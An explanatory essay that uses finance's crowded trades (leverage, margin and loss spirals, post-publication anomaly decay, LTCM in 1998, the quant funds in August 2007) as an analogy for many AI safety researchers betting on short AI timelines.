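# Crowded trades in finance as an analogy for crowded AI safety research bets

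## What a crowded trade is and what it is compared with

In finance, a trade is crowded when so many investors hold the same position, relative to how easily they can sell it, that their own buying and selling drives its return and risk. Profits shrink as more money comes in, and if some holders have to sell quickly, the others lose money too. AI safety research, which aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm, may also be crowded, since many of its researchers are preparing for the possibility that AI transforms the world within a few years. The lessons of crowded trades may not apply to these researchers, even though both fields talk about bets and portfolios.

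In the financial case, three funds own the same corporate bonds, which trade only a few times a week, and each fund bought them partly with borrowed money. One fund loses heavily on something unrelated. Its lender asks for cash, so it sells the bonds, and because there are few buyers, it sells them cheaply. Lenders value everyone's holdings at the latest price, so the sale makes the other two funds poorer as well, and their lenders start to ask for cash, even though neither fund made a mistake and there was no bad news about the bonds.

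### Borrowing, selling short and getting out

Financial leverage is an investor's assets divided by the investor's own capital. A fund with $10 million of its own that borrows $30 million and buys $40 million of bonds has financial leverage of 4. If the bonds fall by 5%, the fund loses $2 million, or 20% of its capital. Its financial leverage rises to 38 divided by 8, or 4.75, even though it hasn't borrowed any more. To get back to 4, it must sell $6 million of bonds and use the money to repay part of its loan, which traders call deleveraging.

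Margin is the share of a position that the lender requires the investor to pay for with its own money. At a margin of 25%, a fund with $10 million can hold $40 million of bonds. If the lender gets nervous and raises the margin to 40%, the same $10 million supports only $25 million of bonds. The fund then has to find more cash or sell $15 million of bonds, even though their price has not changed. The lender's demand for more cash or collateral is called a margin call.

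Hedge funds as a group borrow heavily. The Federal Reserve's *Leverage in the Financial Sector*, from May 2026, describes their financial leverage as stable at record-high levels. The Atlantic Council's *As markets turn volatile, leverage is back in the spotlight* puts their mean leverage at eight times net asset value, up from about five in 2016. This is gross leverage, which adds together long positions, short positions and derivatives, so it is higher than the ratio of assets to capital would be.

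Selling short means borrowing a share, selling it, and buying it back later to return it. Someone who sells short at $50 and buys back at $40 makes $10. If the price rises to $70 instead, they lose $20, and the potential loss is unlimited. A long/short portfolio holds some securities and has sold others short. For example, an investor might own $100 of one carmaker's shares and have sold short $100 of another's. If both fall by 10%, the gain and loss cancel. If the first falls by 4% and the second by 7%, the investor makes $3. The profit depends on the difference between the two returns and very little on the market as a whole. That looks safe, which is one reason such portfolios often use a lot of borrowed money.

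Liquidity is how easily investors can sell a large holding quickly without pushing the price down. If investors trade $10 million of a share each day and a careful seller keeps to a fifth of that, a $40 million holding takes 20 trading days to sell. If five funds each sell a $40 million holding at the same time and together keep to that fifth, they need 100 trading days to finish. Macrosynergy's *Crowded trades and consequences* uses a similar measure of crowding, the value of active institutional holdings relative to trading volume.

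Price impact is how far a trader's own buying or selling moves the price. In *When Everyone Runs for the Exit* (2009), the economist Lasse Heje Pedersen gives an example in which two funds each hold 8 shares, the price is 116, and each share sold lowers it by 1. One fund loses money elsewhere and has to sell all 8 shares. If it sells alone, the price drops to 108 and the fund gets an average of 112 a share. If the second fund learns of the sale, it expects the price to fall, so it sells its shares too, planning to buy them back afterwards. The price then drops to 100, and both funds get an average of only 108 a share. The second fund buys its shares back at an average of 104, gaining 4 a share.

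So the second fund sold even though no lender was forcing it to. Other traders with enough spare capital could have stopped the run, because they would have competed to buy the shares and kept the price from overshooting. Pedersen concludes that a run requires selling that is large relative to the capital of potential buyers, and that such buyers may be absent because it takes time to build the expertise to trade a particular asset.

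### What makes a trade crowded

*Zooming In on Equity Factor Crowding* (2020) notes at the outset that for every share someone buys, someone else sells one. The two sides of a trade are therefore equal in shares, but one can be more crowded than the other because their holders may behave differently later. Funds with similar signals, lenders and loss limits will tend to trade on the same day, while thousands of households with nothing in common will not. *Radical Complexity* (2021) likewise defines crowded strategies as those that lead to correlated trades, with many managers entering or leaving at once.

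Practitioners have not settled on a measure of crowding. *Model-Free Market Risk Hedging Using Crowding Networks* (2023) notes that the industry uses the term widely but with varying meanings and methods. A 2025 study by BlackRock researchers, summarised in Morningstar's *The Investing Risk You Might Be Overlooking When Buying Popular Stocks*, looks at the share of a stock held by smaller, more active and faster-trading investors. Macrosynergy's ratio concerns how long holders would need to exit their positions, so a stock could easily score high on one measure and low on the other.

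The holders need not be copying one another, either. Pedersen points to the textbook model of investing, in which everyone who analyses the same data ends up with the same portfolio, the one with the highest return for its risk. Real funds hold more varied portfolios, but they all seek high returns for the risk they take. *Penalize the Common Trade* (2026) gives an updated version in which two teams build funds on quite different AI models, but both systems buy the same assets after good news and sell them after losses, so the differences in code make no difference to the market. Researchers who take pride in thinking for themselves might likewise form a crowd by reading the same evidence with the same care.

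*Zooming In on Equity Factor Crowding* describes three harms from crowding. First, competition for the same extra return gradually reduces it, and a trade's capacity is the amount of capital it can take before that return is gone. Second, the investors' orders add up, so each investor pays for more price impact than its own orders would cause. Third, where portfolios overlap, one fund's liquidation can set off others in a loss spiral, in which losses force sales, sales lower prices, and lower prices cause more losses among all who hold the same assets. The usual examples of a loss spiral are the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management in 1998 and the quantitative funds in August 2007. These harms don't make a crowded trade foolish. *Radical Complexity* treats crowding as often unavoidable and raises the question of whether the investor is paid enough for the risk.

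A recent case involves Leopold Aschenbrenner, who once worked on OpenAI's "Superalignment" team, which studied how to control very capable AI. In 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, an essay arguing that artificial general intelligence could arrive within years, and started a hedge fund of the same name. The fund used borrowed money to buy into chips, memory, data centres and power, and bet against software companies such as Adobe. According to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*, the fund peaked at $45 billion in assets and reported a 439% return for the first half of 2026. Then AI shares fell, the bet against software also lost money, and the banks made margin calls. On 30 July, the date given in The Business Times' *Rise and fall of Situational Awareness*, the fund sold most of its listed shares, many of them to the investment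 firm Citadel. Some of the shares recovered soon afterwards.

*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) puts the fund's financial leverage at four times, so a 25% fall across all its holdings would wipe out its capital. It classes the episode as correlated selling across a crowded trade, because most AI stocks, and not only this fund's, moved by 30% or more in two weeks. That alone is weak evidence, since shares in one industry also fall together when investors change their minds about the industry, and investors were having doubts about the cost of the AI build-out. Some shares rebounded quickly, which fits forced selling better than a change of mind. The same month, the Bank of England (2026) had named concentration, correlated positions and growing financial leverage as things that widen the scope for sudden moves in share prices. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness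 rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* reports that the fund went on to build a substantial new portfolio of AI shares and options.

### Timelines, and the other meaning of "leverage"

People in AI safety use "timelines" to mean the time left until transformative AI. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its aims conflicted with ours, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Under short timelines it arrives within a few years, and under long timelines it takes a decade or more. Ord recounts that before ChatGPT, a wait of 10 to 20 years counted as short. Many people who now expect that wait are considered to have long timelines.

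Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026) defines timelines by a narrower event, the full automation of AI research and development, which happens by the end of 2027 in short timelines, 2035 in medium ones and 2045 in long ones. These are scenarios to plan for, and someone can plan for one without thinking it likely. Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, and he gives it about a one in five chance of arriving within five years.

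People may work on a scenario they think improbable because their work may do more good there. Scenario leverage is how much good a unit of work does if a given scenario turns out to be the real one. Suppose one project lowers the chance of catastrophe by 3 in a million, but only if timelines are short, and another lowers it by 1 in a million, but only if they are long. The first has three times the scenario leverage. If short timelines have a probability of 20% and long ones 80%, the expected reduction is 0.6 in a million for the first project and 0.8 for the second, so the second is better. At 30% and 70%, the figures are 0.9 and 0.7, so the first is better.

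Forethought calls this quantity "leverage", as is common in the field. A commenter under Ord's essay, for example, writes that "Short timelines have more leverage." In The Decoder's headline, the same word means borrowed money. The two meanings are unrelated. Financial leverage is debt that magnifies an investor's gains and losses and gives the lender the means to force a sale. Scenario leverage is a feature of a possible future and involves no debt, and more of it is a reason to work on that scenario.

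### The comparison, row by row

The two fields might correspond in the following ways. Nobody has established any of these pairings, and whether each one holds depends on the answer to the question beside it.

| In markets | In AI safety research | Question to test |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | Researchers and their working hours | Does each extra researcher add less than the one before, as each extra dollar in a trade does? |
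| A trade | A scenario that the work assumes, such as short timelines | If the scenario turns out wrong, is the work lost, or does much of it keep its worth? |
| Return | Reduction in risk | Do newcomers take anything away from those already at work? |
| A fund's lender | A research funder | Can a funder start a rush for the exit, as a margin call can? |
| Price | Nothing obvious | What, if anything, warns people that a topic is too full? |

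The gap in the last row also affects the starting definition. Whether a trade is crowded depends partly on how easily its holders can sell, and a researcher who gives up on a topic has no one to sell it to.

### Where the comparison comes from

Others have compared research to a market before. In *Science Bubbles*, the philosophers David Budtz Pedersen and Vincent Hendricks (2014) argued that fashions in funding and research management may turn science into something like a bubble economy, with truth and reliability the first to suffer. Budtz Pedersen (not the Pedersen of the two funds) repeated the argument for a wider audience in LSE's *Overhyped and concentrated investments in research funding are leading to unsustainable science* (2014), where he quoted a former head of Germany's central bank on how cheap and plentiful money promotes asset-price bubbles. His example was neuroscience,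 where he feared that high expectations could drain the research system of resources and new ideas, and that a lack of "risk diversification" could make the public lose confidence in science.

Calling something a bubble means claiming that people pay more for it than it is worth. A crowded trade, by contrast, can rest on a sound idea and still ruin its holders, and Aschenbrenner may turn out to be an example. The concept of a crowded trade is more useful for AI safety because it lets someone ask whether too many people are working on short timelines without first having to show that short timelines are wrong.

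Writers in effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and overlaps heavily with AI safety, have borrowed from investors more directly. *Uncorrelated Bets*, a post on the movement's forum, takes up hedge fund founder Ray Dalio's advice to spread money over bets that do not fail together, though commenters dispute whether it carries over to charity. Within AI safety, Kidd (2023) comes close in *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, which calls for a portfolio of research agendas with "decorrelated failure modes", meaning they would not all fail for the same reason. Ord suspects that the people working on the AI transition may be "actively betting" on early transformative AI rather than just hedging against it, but admits that their full portfolio is hard to know.

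These writers borrow the idea of diversification from finance, but not the mechanisms specific to a crowded trade, such as shrinking returns, price impact and forced exits. No published work seems to have applied those mechanisms to AI safety research, so the full comparison has to combine financial economics with studies of how scientists choose their problems and arguments about when transformative AI will arrive.

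## How crowding uses up the return on a trade

A crowded trade can return less than its holders expected even if nobody borrows, panics or is forced to sell. Their profit depends on the asset being mispriced, and their own orders help correct the price.

Suppose a company has two classes of share with identical rights, and class A trades at $104 while class B trades at $96. An investor buys a B share and sells an A share short. If the two prices meet, the investor makes $8, whether they meet at $100 or at $60. But buying B pushes its price up, and shorting A pushes its price down. Once the first orders have moved each price by $1, the gap is $6, which is the most the next investor can make. After another dollar on each side, it is $4. If trading costs, such as the fee for borrowing the A share, come to $2 for each pair of shares, nobody has a reason to trade once the gap is down to $2, so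 that much of the mispricing remains.

Latecomers to a trade benefit earlier investors. An investor who got in when the gap was $8 has made $4 by the time it narrows to $4. So Larry Swedroe, chief research officer of the advisory firm Buckingham Strategic Wealth, advises getting into a trade before it becomes crowded. But most funds repeat a strategy month after month. Newcomers raise the value of the cheap shares such a fund already owns and leave it fewer cheap shares to buy the next month.

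### Why entrants go past the best size

Suppose a trade returns 10% a year, minus 1 percentage point for every billion dollars committed to it, and the same money could earn 4% elsewhere. The surplus in the table is the total that investors in the trade earn above that 4%.

| Money in the trade | Return | Surplus per year | Change due to the last billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 9% | $50 million | +$50 million |
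| $2 billion | 8% | $80 million | +$30 million |
| $3 billion | 7% | $90 million | +$10 million |
| $4 billion | 6% | $80 million | −$10 million |
| $5 billion | 5% | $50 million | −$30 million |
| $6 billion | 4% | $0 | −$50 million |

With K billion dollars in the trade, the surplus is K × (6 − K)% of a billion dollars, which is greatest when K is 3. But investors keep adding money beyond $3 billion. Whoever brings the fourth billion will earn 6% on it, which is $20 million more than it would earn elsewhere. The investors already in the trade see their return drop from 7% to 6% on $3 billion, which costs them $30 million. The investors as a group, including the newcomer, are therefore $10 million worse off. Others make the same comparison as the newcomer and add a fifth and a sixth billion. At $6 billion the trade has reached its capacity, and the investors together earn only what they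 would have earned without it.

Each investor does the arithmetic correctly but ignores the return its money takes from the others. It compares 4% with the going return, which is an average over all the money in the trade, but the group's gain depends on how much the next billion adds. The fourth billion earns its owner $60 million and takes $30 million from the others, so it adds only $30 million, or 3%, which is less than the 4% it would earn elsewhere.

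How far the funds overshoot depends on how many of them decide separately. A fund with the trade to itself would stop at $3 billion, because it would bear the whole fall in the return. Two equal funds, each choosing its size given the other's, would put in $4 billion between them, and five would put in $5 billion. For n funds the total is 6n/(n + 1) billion dollars, which approaches $6 billion as n grows. More skill at judging the trade wouldn't reduce the overshoot, since all the funds already know the true return.

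According to Swedroe, the investment researcher Claude Erb asked in 2014 whether investors had "overgrazed" the stock market, as herders do when each adds one more animal to a shared pasture. The image fits the investors, but part of what they lose goes to the people who sold them the cheap shares, who got a better price because so many were bidding. Crowding can also hurt bystanders. In *Investor crowding*, Perras and Wagner (2026) use the word slightly differently, to mean money concentrating in a few leading stocks, and argue that this leaves people who passively hold the whole index with a less diversified portfolio.

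Investors in a real trade don't have a schedule of returns like the one in the table. They have to guess both the starting return and how fast it falls, mostly from the records of strategies that used to pay more.

### A strategy that kept paying less

One of the clearest records comes from Khandani and Lo's *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007). They simulated a simple long/short portfolio that each day bought the US shares that had done worse than average the day before and sold short those that had done better. This contrarian strategy profits when prices overreact and then reverse, and it also earns a reward for buying from people in a hurry to sell.

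Before costs, the strategy returned an average of 1.38% a day in 1995, 0.44% in 2000 and 0.13% in the first eight months of 2007. The return rose in some years, such as from 0.31% in 2001 to 0.45% in 2002. Nobody earned the 1995 return, which would come to about 345% a year, because doing so would have required adjusting positions in nearly 4,800 stocks every day. Khandani and Lo used the strategy to gauge conditions for funds with similar strategies.

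Over the same years, investors put much more money into such funds. Average assets per fund in the two relevant categories of a hedge fund database rose from $62 million in January 1994 to $229 million in July 2007, and total assets were over $160 billion at the start of 2007. Khandani and Lo plot total assets against the strategy's return, and the return fell as assets rose. This fits the worked example, but it is weak evidence that the growth in assets caused the fall in returns, because many other things also changed between 1995 and 2007.

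Khandani and Lo list other causes, including better trading technology and a change to quoting share prices in cents rather than fractions of a dollar. Cheaper trading shrinks the return before costs, even if the profit after costs doesn't change. In the example of the two share classes, if the cost of trading falls from $2 to $1, investors keep trading until the gap is $1. The largest returns in the simulation came from the smallest tenth of companies, whose shares are expensive to trade, and their average daily return fell from 3.57% to 0.57%. Among the largest companies, it was only 0.04% even in 1995, so there was little to compete away.

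Khandani and Lo also mention that share prices had become less volatile, which leaves contrarians less to profit from. This is partly linked to crowding, because contrarians reduce volatility by buying what others are selling, and Khandani and Lo suggest that the growth of contrarians' capital may explain some of the decline.

### Borrowing to keep the return up

Money kept arriving even as the strategy's returns fell, which Khandani and Lo attribute to managers borrowing more to keep delivering the returns their clients expected. In the worked example, a fund that joined when the trade paid 7% might see the return drop to 5%. If it has $100 million of its own and borrows $200 million at 4%, it earns $15 million on the $300 million, pays $8 million in interest and keeps $7 million. Its clients get 7% again and have no reason to leave. But the borrowed $200 million adds to the crowding and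 lowers the return further for everyone, and if the trade goes wrong, the fund loses three times as much of its capital as it would have without borrowing.

Khandani and Lo calculated how much leverage the contrarian strategy would have needed each year to match its 1998 return of 0.57% a day. They used gross leverage, so a fund with $100 of long positions, $100 of short positions and $100 of its own money has a ratio of 2. The required ratio rose from 2 in 1998 to about 2.6 in 2000, 7.8 in 2006 and almost 9 in 2007. These figures are hypothetical because funds did not disclose their actual leverage, but if funds increased their leverage similarly, it would help explain why the losses of August 2007 were so severe.

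### Crowding or a lucky result

A strategy's returns can also fade because it never worked as well as it seemed to. If researchers test 1,000 worthless ways of picking shares, about 50 will pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance by luck. If journals publish only those 50, the returns will vanish after publication, and readers might blame crowding even though nobody had traded on the strategies.

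McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, used timing to separate the two explanations. They collected 97 "anomalies", which are company characteristics that published studies had linked to higher or lower share returns. For each one they built a long/short portfolio and tracked its return over the period the original study covered, the gap before publication (56 months on average), and the years after publication, up to 2013. If the original result was luck, the return should fall as soon as the original study's data end. If other investors use up the return, much of the fall should come after publication, when they can read about it.

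In the original periods, the portfolios earned an average of 0.582% a month. McLean and Pontiff estimate that returns were 26% lower between the end of those periods and publication, and 58% lower after publication. They treat the 26% as an upper limit on the effect of luck, because some investors read drafts and start trading early. They attribute the other 32 percentage points to trading by investors who learned of the anomaly from the research.

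That last number is uncertain. The simple averages were 0.402% a month in the gap before publication and 0.264% after it, which makes the declines 31% and 55% and attributes 24 points to publication. In McLean and Pontiff's 2013 draft, which covered 82 characteristics, the declines were about 10% and 35%, a difference of 25 points. Publication seems to have removed between a quarter and a third of these anomalies' original return.

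A general decline in returns over the decades might produce the same pattern, since publication always comes later than the original data. McLean and Pontiff checked this by comparing each anomaly with the average of all the anomalies in the same month, and the drop after publication was still 53%. They also found signs of crowding. Before publication, short sellers bet slightly more heavily against the shares that an anomaly marked as overpriced than against those it marked as underpriced, and the difference roughly tripled afterward. Returns fell less for shares that were costly to trade. After publication, an anomaly's returns also began to move together with those of other published anomalies, as they would if the same funds were trading all of them.

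Around two-fifths of the original return survived publication, perhaps because of trading costs or because some of it was fair pay for bearing risk. Investors have no reason to compete away fair pay for risk just because it has been publicized.

Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, are more inclined to blame luck. They rebuilt 72 published anomalies with US data from 1963 to 2014 and measured each one's Sharpe ratio, which is its return relative to how much that return fluctuates. The ratio fell by 43% on average after publication. They then tried to predict which anomalies would fade most. Some variables measured how easily other investors could trade on the anomaly too, such as the size and liquidity of the shares involved. Others measured how likely it was that the original researchers had fitted their rule to noise, including the number of steps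 in the calculation and how much the result shrank without the most influential 0.1% of observations.

Signs of a lucky result explained 15% of the variation in how much anomalies faded, and the year of publication explained 30%. Measures of easy entry explained 11% alone but added only 2 percentage points to the other two. Falck and colleagues found that the average strategy began to weaken about a year and a half before publication, when drafts start to circulate, and that it weakened so quickly that an inflow of capital may not explain it. McLean and Pontiff's estimates for single years look more like the effect of a crowd that gathers slowly. The declines were deepest in the third and fourth years after publication, though they warn against reading much into such small samples.

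The case against crowding is weaker than those percentages suggest. The year of publication fits both explanations, because by 2005 hedge funds had more money to put into a new anomaly than in 1985, but researchers had also already found more of the genuine ones. The variables for easy entry measure how much room there was for capital, not how much came in. Anomalies in large companies' shares, which can absorb more money, did fade more. Falck and colleagues conclude that both forces contributed. A study by Chordia, Subrahmanyam and Tong, which Swedroe cites, comes closer to measuring the money invested. The returns of the 12 anomalies they examined roughly halved as trading became cheaper, and they link the decline to growth in hedge fund assets, short selling and turnover.

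Luck and crowding can also make each other worse. Suppose that 2 points of the 10% starting return in the worked example were a fluke, so that the trade really pays 8% minus 1 point per billion. The best size is then $2 billion and the capacity is $4 billion. Investors who trust the original 10% will still fill the trade to $6 billion, where it pays 2%, and they will earn $120 million a year less than they would have elsewhere. Had they known the true return, they would have stopped at $4 billion and done no worse than elsewhere, so the whole shortfall comes from the bad estimate. Someone looking at the result afterwards could easily blame the crowd alone.

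### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies keep finding strategies that fade, and crowding remains a popular explanation. *AlphaAgent* (2025) introduces a system that uses a language model to invent trading signals, and compares them with well-known signals for Chinese shares over five years. The correlation between the well-known signals' forecasts and later returns fell from between 0.022 and 0.036 to nearly zero, while the correlation for the new signals stayed at around 0.02. The paper attributes the decline largely to crowding. That may be right, but the comparison doesn't show why the older signals stopped working.

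*Trading with the Devil* (2025) follows a trading strategy built on TimesFM, a public forecasting model whose release dates are known exactly, and retrains the model every week on the latest 12 months of data. The strategy's Sharpe ratio drifted downwards, with no sudden change when the first or second version of the model came out. Gradual crowding would produce this pattern, but so would slow market changes unrelated to crowding.

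Some of a strategy's return would fade even if nobody else traded it. *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (2026) compares strategies' performance in pre-launch simulations with their first six and twelve months of real trading. Performance fell in nearly every asset class. Part of the drop is mechanical, because a strategy measured from a high point in its record tends to look worse afterwards.

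An earlier version of *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) fitted a curve to the declining returns of several strategies and interpreted departures from it as crowding. The revised version drops that interpretation, on the grounds that changes in risk, volatility, trading costs or the sample of shares, or chance, can produce a similar decline.

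## How shared positions amplify losses: LTCM in 1998 and quantitative funds in August 2007

When the return on a trade shrinks, investors lose money slowly and can leave when they like. But if they have borrowed to buy the same assets as each other, they can lose most of their capital within weeks in a loss spiral. Simple algebra shows how much the spiral adds to the first fall in price.

A fund with $1 of its own capital and L dollars of assets has financial leverage of L and debt of L − 1 dollars. If prices fall by a fraction x, the fund loses Lx and its capital drops to 1 − Lx. To bring its financial leverage back to L, it can keep only L(1 − Lx) of assets. It still has L(1 − x), so it must sell the difference, L(L − 1)x, which is a fraction (L − 1)x of its original assets. A 1% fall in prices therefore forces a fund with financial leverage of 4 to sell 3% of its assets, and a fund with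 financial leverage of 25 to sell 24%.

Suppose that selling everything one fund owns would lower the price by 0.5%, and that smaller sales lower it in proportion. If a fund with financial leverage of 25 sells 24% of its assets after a 1% price fall, it pushes the price down by another 0.12%. This forces the fund to sell a little more, which lowers the price by about 0.014%, and so on. The total fall is 1.14%, so the fund's own selling adds little to its losses if no other fund holds these assets.

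If four such funds hold the assets, each sells 24% after the first fall, and together they lower the price by 0.48%. The next round lowers it by 0.23% and the one after by 0.11%. Each fall is 48% of the one before, and the whole series adds up to 1% divided by (1 − 0.48), or 1.92%. For n identical funds, the first fall x grows to about

x / (1 − 0.005n(L − 1)).

| Identical funds | Extra fall from the first round of sales | Total fall |
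|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12% | 1.14% |
| 2 | 0.24% | 1.32% |
| 4 | 0.48% | 1.92% |
| 6 | 0.72% | 3.57% |
| 8 | 0.96% | 25% |

The last figure, 25%, can't be right even on the model's own assumptions. Eight funds selling everything they own would lower the price by 4%, so the total fall, including the first 1%, can't exceed 5%. A fall of 4% is already enough to wipe out a fund with financial leverage of 25. The formula is a first-order model, so it treats every effect as small and proportional. It ignores that a fund has less left to sell after each round and that bargain hunters buy when the price is low. The 25% is a sign that the approximation has broken down and shouldn't be read as a forecast.

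The formula is more useful for smaller numbers of funds. The number of funds, their financial leverage and their price impact matter only through their product, so an increase in one can offset a decrease in another. If each fund's full sale moved the price by 1% instead of 0.5%, four funds would do as much damage as eight do at 0.5%. If the four funds had financial leverage of 5 instead of 25, they would turn the 1% fall into 1.09% instead of 1.92%. A fund that knows its own position exactly, but not that three others hold the same one, will expect a fall of 1.14% and get 1.92%.

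### When lenders raise margins

The formula assumes that lenders will always finance the same multiple of a fund's capital, but in practice they often lend less when prices fall. *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2008) analyzes the consequences. It distinguishes market liquidity, the ease of trading an asset, from funding liquidity, the ease with which traders can borrow. Each depends on the other, partly because it is traders with plenty of funding who buy when others need to sell.

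In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, customers need to buy or sell but don't all arrive at the same time. Speculators trade with whoever comes first and wait for the customers on the other side. Lenders finance the speculators and set margins to limit their own risk. The price may drop because the asset is worth less, or only because the sellers have arrived before the buyers. Lenders who can't tell the difference take the drop as a sign that the asset has become riskier, so they raise margins. The speculators then have to cut their positions, the price drops further, and margins rise again. Brunnermeier and Pedersen call this a margin spiral. Lenders who know that the drop is temporary can accept lower margins, because an asset that trades below its value is likely to recover.

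The margin spiral and the loss spiral reinforce each other. In the model, the effect of a loss of capital on the price is a series like the one above, in which each term is one more round of losses, sales and lower prices. Suppose each spiral alone would turn 40% of every fall into a further fall. Either one would then turn a 1% fall into a 1.67% fall. Together, they turn 80% of every fall into a further fall, so a 1% fall becomes a 5% fall.

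The price can also jump. In one of Brunnermeier and Pedersen's numerical examples, the price of an asset worth 120 can settle either at 120, where margins are low and speculators can afford to hold it, or at about 94, where margins are high and they can't. After a large enough loss to the speculators' capital, only the low price is possible, so at some point a tiny further loss sends the price from the high level to the low one. The speculators in this example own none of the asset at the start, so the whole drop comes from margins. If they already held the asset, their losses on it would make the drop worse.

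This could explain how a small piece of bad news does great damage. Brunnermeier and Pedersen's example is Russia's 1998 debt default, which cost investors very little compared with the value of US shares and bonds but shook markets around the world. They also show that margins on futures contracts for the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, rose in the crises of 1987, 1990, 1998 and 2007. That fits a margin spiral, although an exchange would also raise margins in a dangerous market without one.

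### What Long-Term Capital Management did

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), the hedge fund that Russia's default brought down, began trading in February 1994. Its founder, John Meriwether, had run the bond arbitrage group at the investment bank Salomon Brothers, and its partners included Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, two of the best-known economists in finance. LTCM looked for pairs of similar assets whose prices had drifted apart, then bought the cheaper one and sold the more expensive one short.

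The newest US government bond, for instance, usually costs slightly more than one issued some months earlier, because investors pay extra for a bond that is easy to sell. Once the government issues a newer one, the bond loses that advantage, and the price gap should close. LTCM also traded the shares of Royal Dutch and Shell, two companies that divided the income of a single oil group 60:40. Their share prices should have matched that split, but they often didn't.

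The gaps were tiny, so LTCM had to borrow to earn a worthwhile return from them. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie describes one such trade in "Arbitrage", a chapter of his book *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006). LTCM took a $5 billion position in government bonds and interest-rate swaps, which are contracts to exchange fixed interest payments for variable ones. In eight months or less, the position made $35 million, or 0.7% of its size. LTCM had committed only $100–125 million of its own capital, so its leverage on the trade was between 40 and 50, and it earned 28–35% on that capital.

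The leverage ratio was lower for the fund as a whole. *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report to Congress from the President's Working Group on Financial Markets (the heads of the US Treasury, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators), describes the fund's history. LTCM earned its investors about 40% a year after fees in 1995 and 1996, and just under 20% in 1997. At the end of 1997 it returned $2.7 billion to them, which reduced its capital to $4.8 billion, but apparently it didn't shrink its positions. In early 1998 its financial leverage was about 27 to 1. MacKenzie points out that this was also the average for the five biggest investment banks at the end of that year.

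MacKenzie rejects the popular view that LTCM's partners were gamblers or trusted their models blindly. They deliberately made their risk estimates more pessimistic than the data suggested. Over five years, the correlations between the fund's types of trade had typically been 0.1 or lower, but the partners ran their analyses with correlations of around 0.3. Their model predicted that the fund's value would fluctuate by 14.5% a year, while the actual figure was 11%. They also tested how the fund would fare in a stock market crash or an Italian default, and set money aside in case lenders suddenly raised margins.

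Even so, they couldn't learn from those five years of data how their trades would behave when many holders wanted to sell at once. Shell shares and Italian government bonds have little economic connection, but their prices can fall on the same day if the same funds own both and need cash.

### The imitators

By 1998 many other funds did own both. Traders had started copying Meriwether's group while it was still at Salomon. Richard Roll, who led research on mortgage securities at Goldman Sachs from 1985 to 1987, told MacKenzie how they did it. The value of such securities depends on how many homeowners will repay their loans early, which is hard to model. When Salomon bought a security that looked only slightly cheap to everyone else, other traders concluded that it must be very cheap according to Salomon's model. They then adjusted their own models until they got the same answer.

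The copying increased once people knew how much LTCM was making. According to Meriwether, traders elsewhere heard things like "LTCM made $2 billion last year. Can't you?" In January 1998 a new fund, Convergence Asset Management, raised $700 million in a month from investors whom LTCM had turned away. LTCM tried to hide its positions and avoided using the same bank for both halves of a trade, but a bank that saw one half could often guess the other.

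Some of the overlap didn't require copying. Traders had known about the price gap between Royal Dutch and Shell long before LTCM existed, and academics had published on it in 1990. Anyone who looked for similar assets with different prices would find many of the same pairs. MacKenzie argues that imitation and independent discovery, in whatever mix, produced a "superportfolio" of partly overlapping positions spread over many firms. Each firm could think of itself as well diversified because it held many unrelated trades, but the other firms held largely the same ones.

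In MacKenzie's view, high leverage made LTCM vulnerable to a large fall, but a loss spiral among the holders of the superportfolio caused the fall.

### Russia's default and the rescue

On 17 August 1998 Russia devalued the rouble and stopped paying some of its debts. Investors worldwide moved money into safe, easily sold assets. This hurt LTCM badly because in many of its trades it owned the riskier or less liquid asset and had sold the safer one short. Arbitrageurs who had lost money in Russia also began selling positions elsewhere to satisfy their lenders.

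LTCM's capital fell from $4.1 billion at the end of July to $2.3 billion at the end of August, when it still had more than $125 billion of assets. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets puts its financial leverage at "more than 25-to-1", but that figure divides August assets by January capital. With the capital LTCM had left at the end of August, the ratio was over 54. Losses had doubled it from about 27, and LTCM would have had to sell about $63 billion of assets to return to that level.

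LTCM couldn't sell nearly that much. Some of its futures positions made up more than a tenth of all outstanding contracts in their markets, and it lost more money whenever it tried to reduce its holdings. During September its lenders became stricter, disputing the daily valuations that determined how much collateral LTCM owed. Many wanted to value its positions at what a forced sale would bring. Bear Stearns, which processed its trades, also demanded extra collateral. By 21 September, any further losses could have made LTCM default within two days.

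A default would have made the lenders' problem much worse. LTCM had derivatives contracts with about 50 firms and short-term borrowing and lending arrangements with about 75, all of which would have rushed to sell its collateral and replace their contracts in the same falling markets. LTCM estimated that its 17 largest counterparties would lose a total of $3 billion to $5 billion. So on 23 September, in talks hosted by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, fourteen of the firms agreed to put about $3.6 billion of their own money into the fund for 90% of it. According to *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, LTCM had lost more than 90% of its capital, and the Federal Reserve feared the effect of a rapid sale of LTCM's positions and related positions held by others.

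Each lender acting alone had good reason to demand more collateral, even though this brought a default closer. Together, the lenders instead supplied capital, which lowers financial leverage without any asset sales. They could do this because they were few enough to meet in one building and each had a lot to lose. Several hundred lenders with small claims would have found it much harder.

It is hard to say how much of LTCM's loss came from other investors holding the same positions. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets gives more weight to investors' rush into safer assets. It says that LTCM had spread its money across the world's markets but made much the same bet in all of them, that the extra return on risky and hard-to-sell assets would shrink. When that extra return rose everywhere, the trades lost money together. Most of them would have lost money under either this account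 or MacKenzie's.

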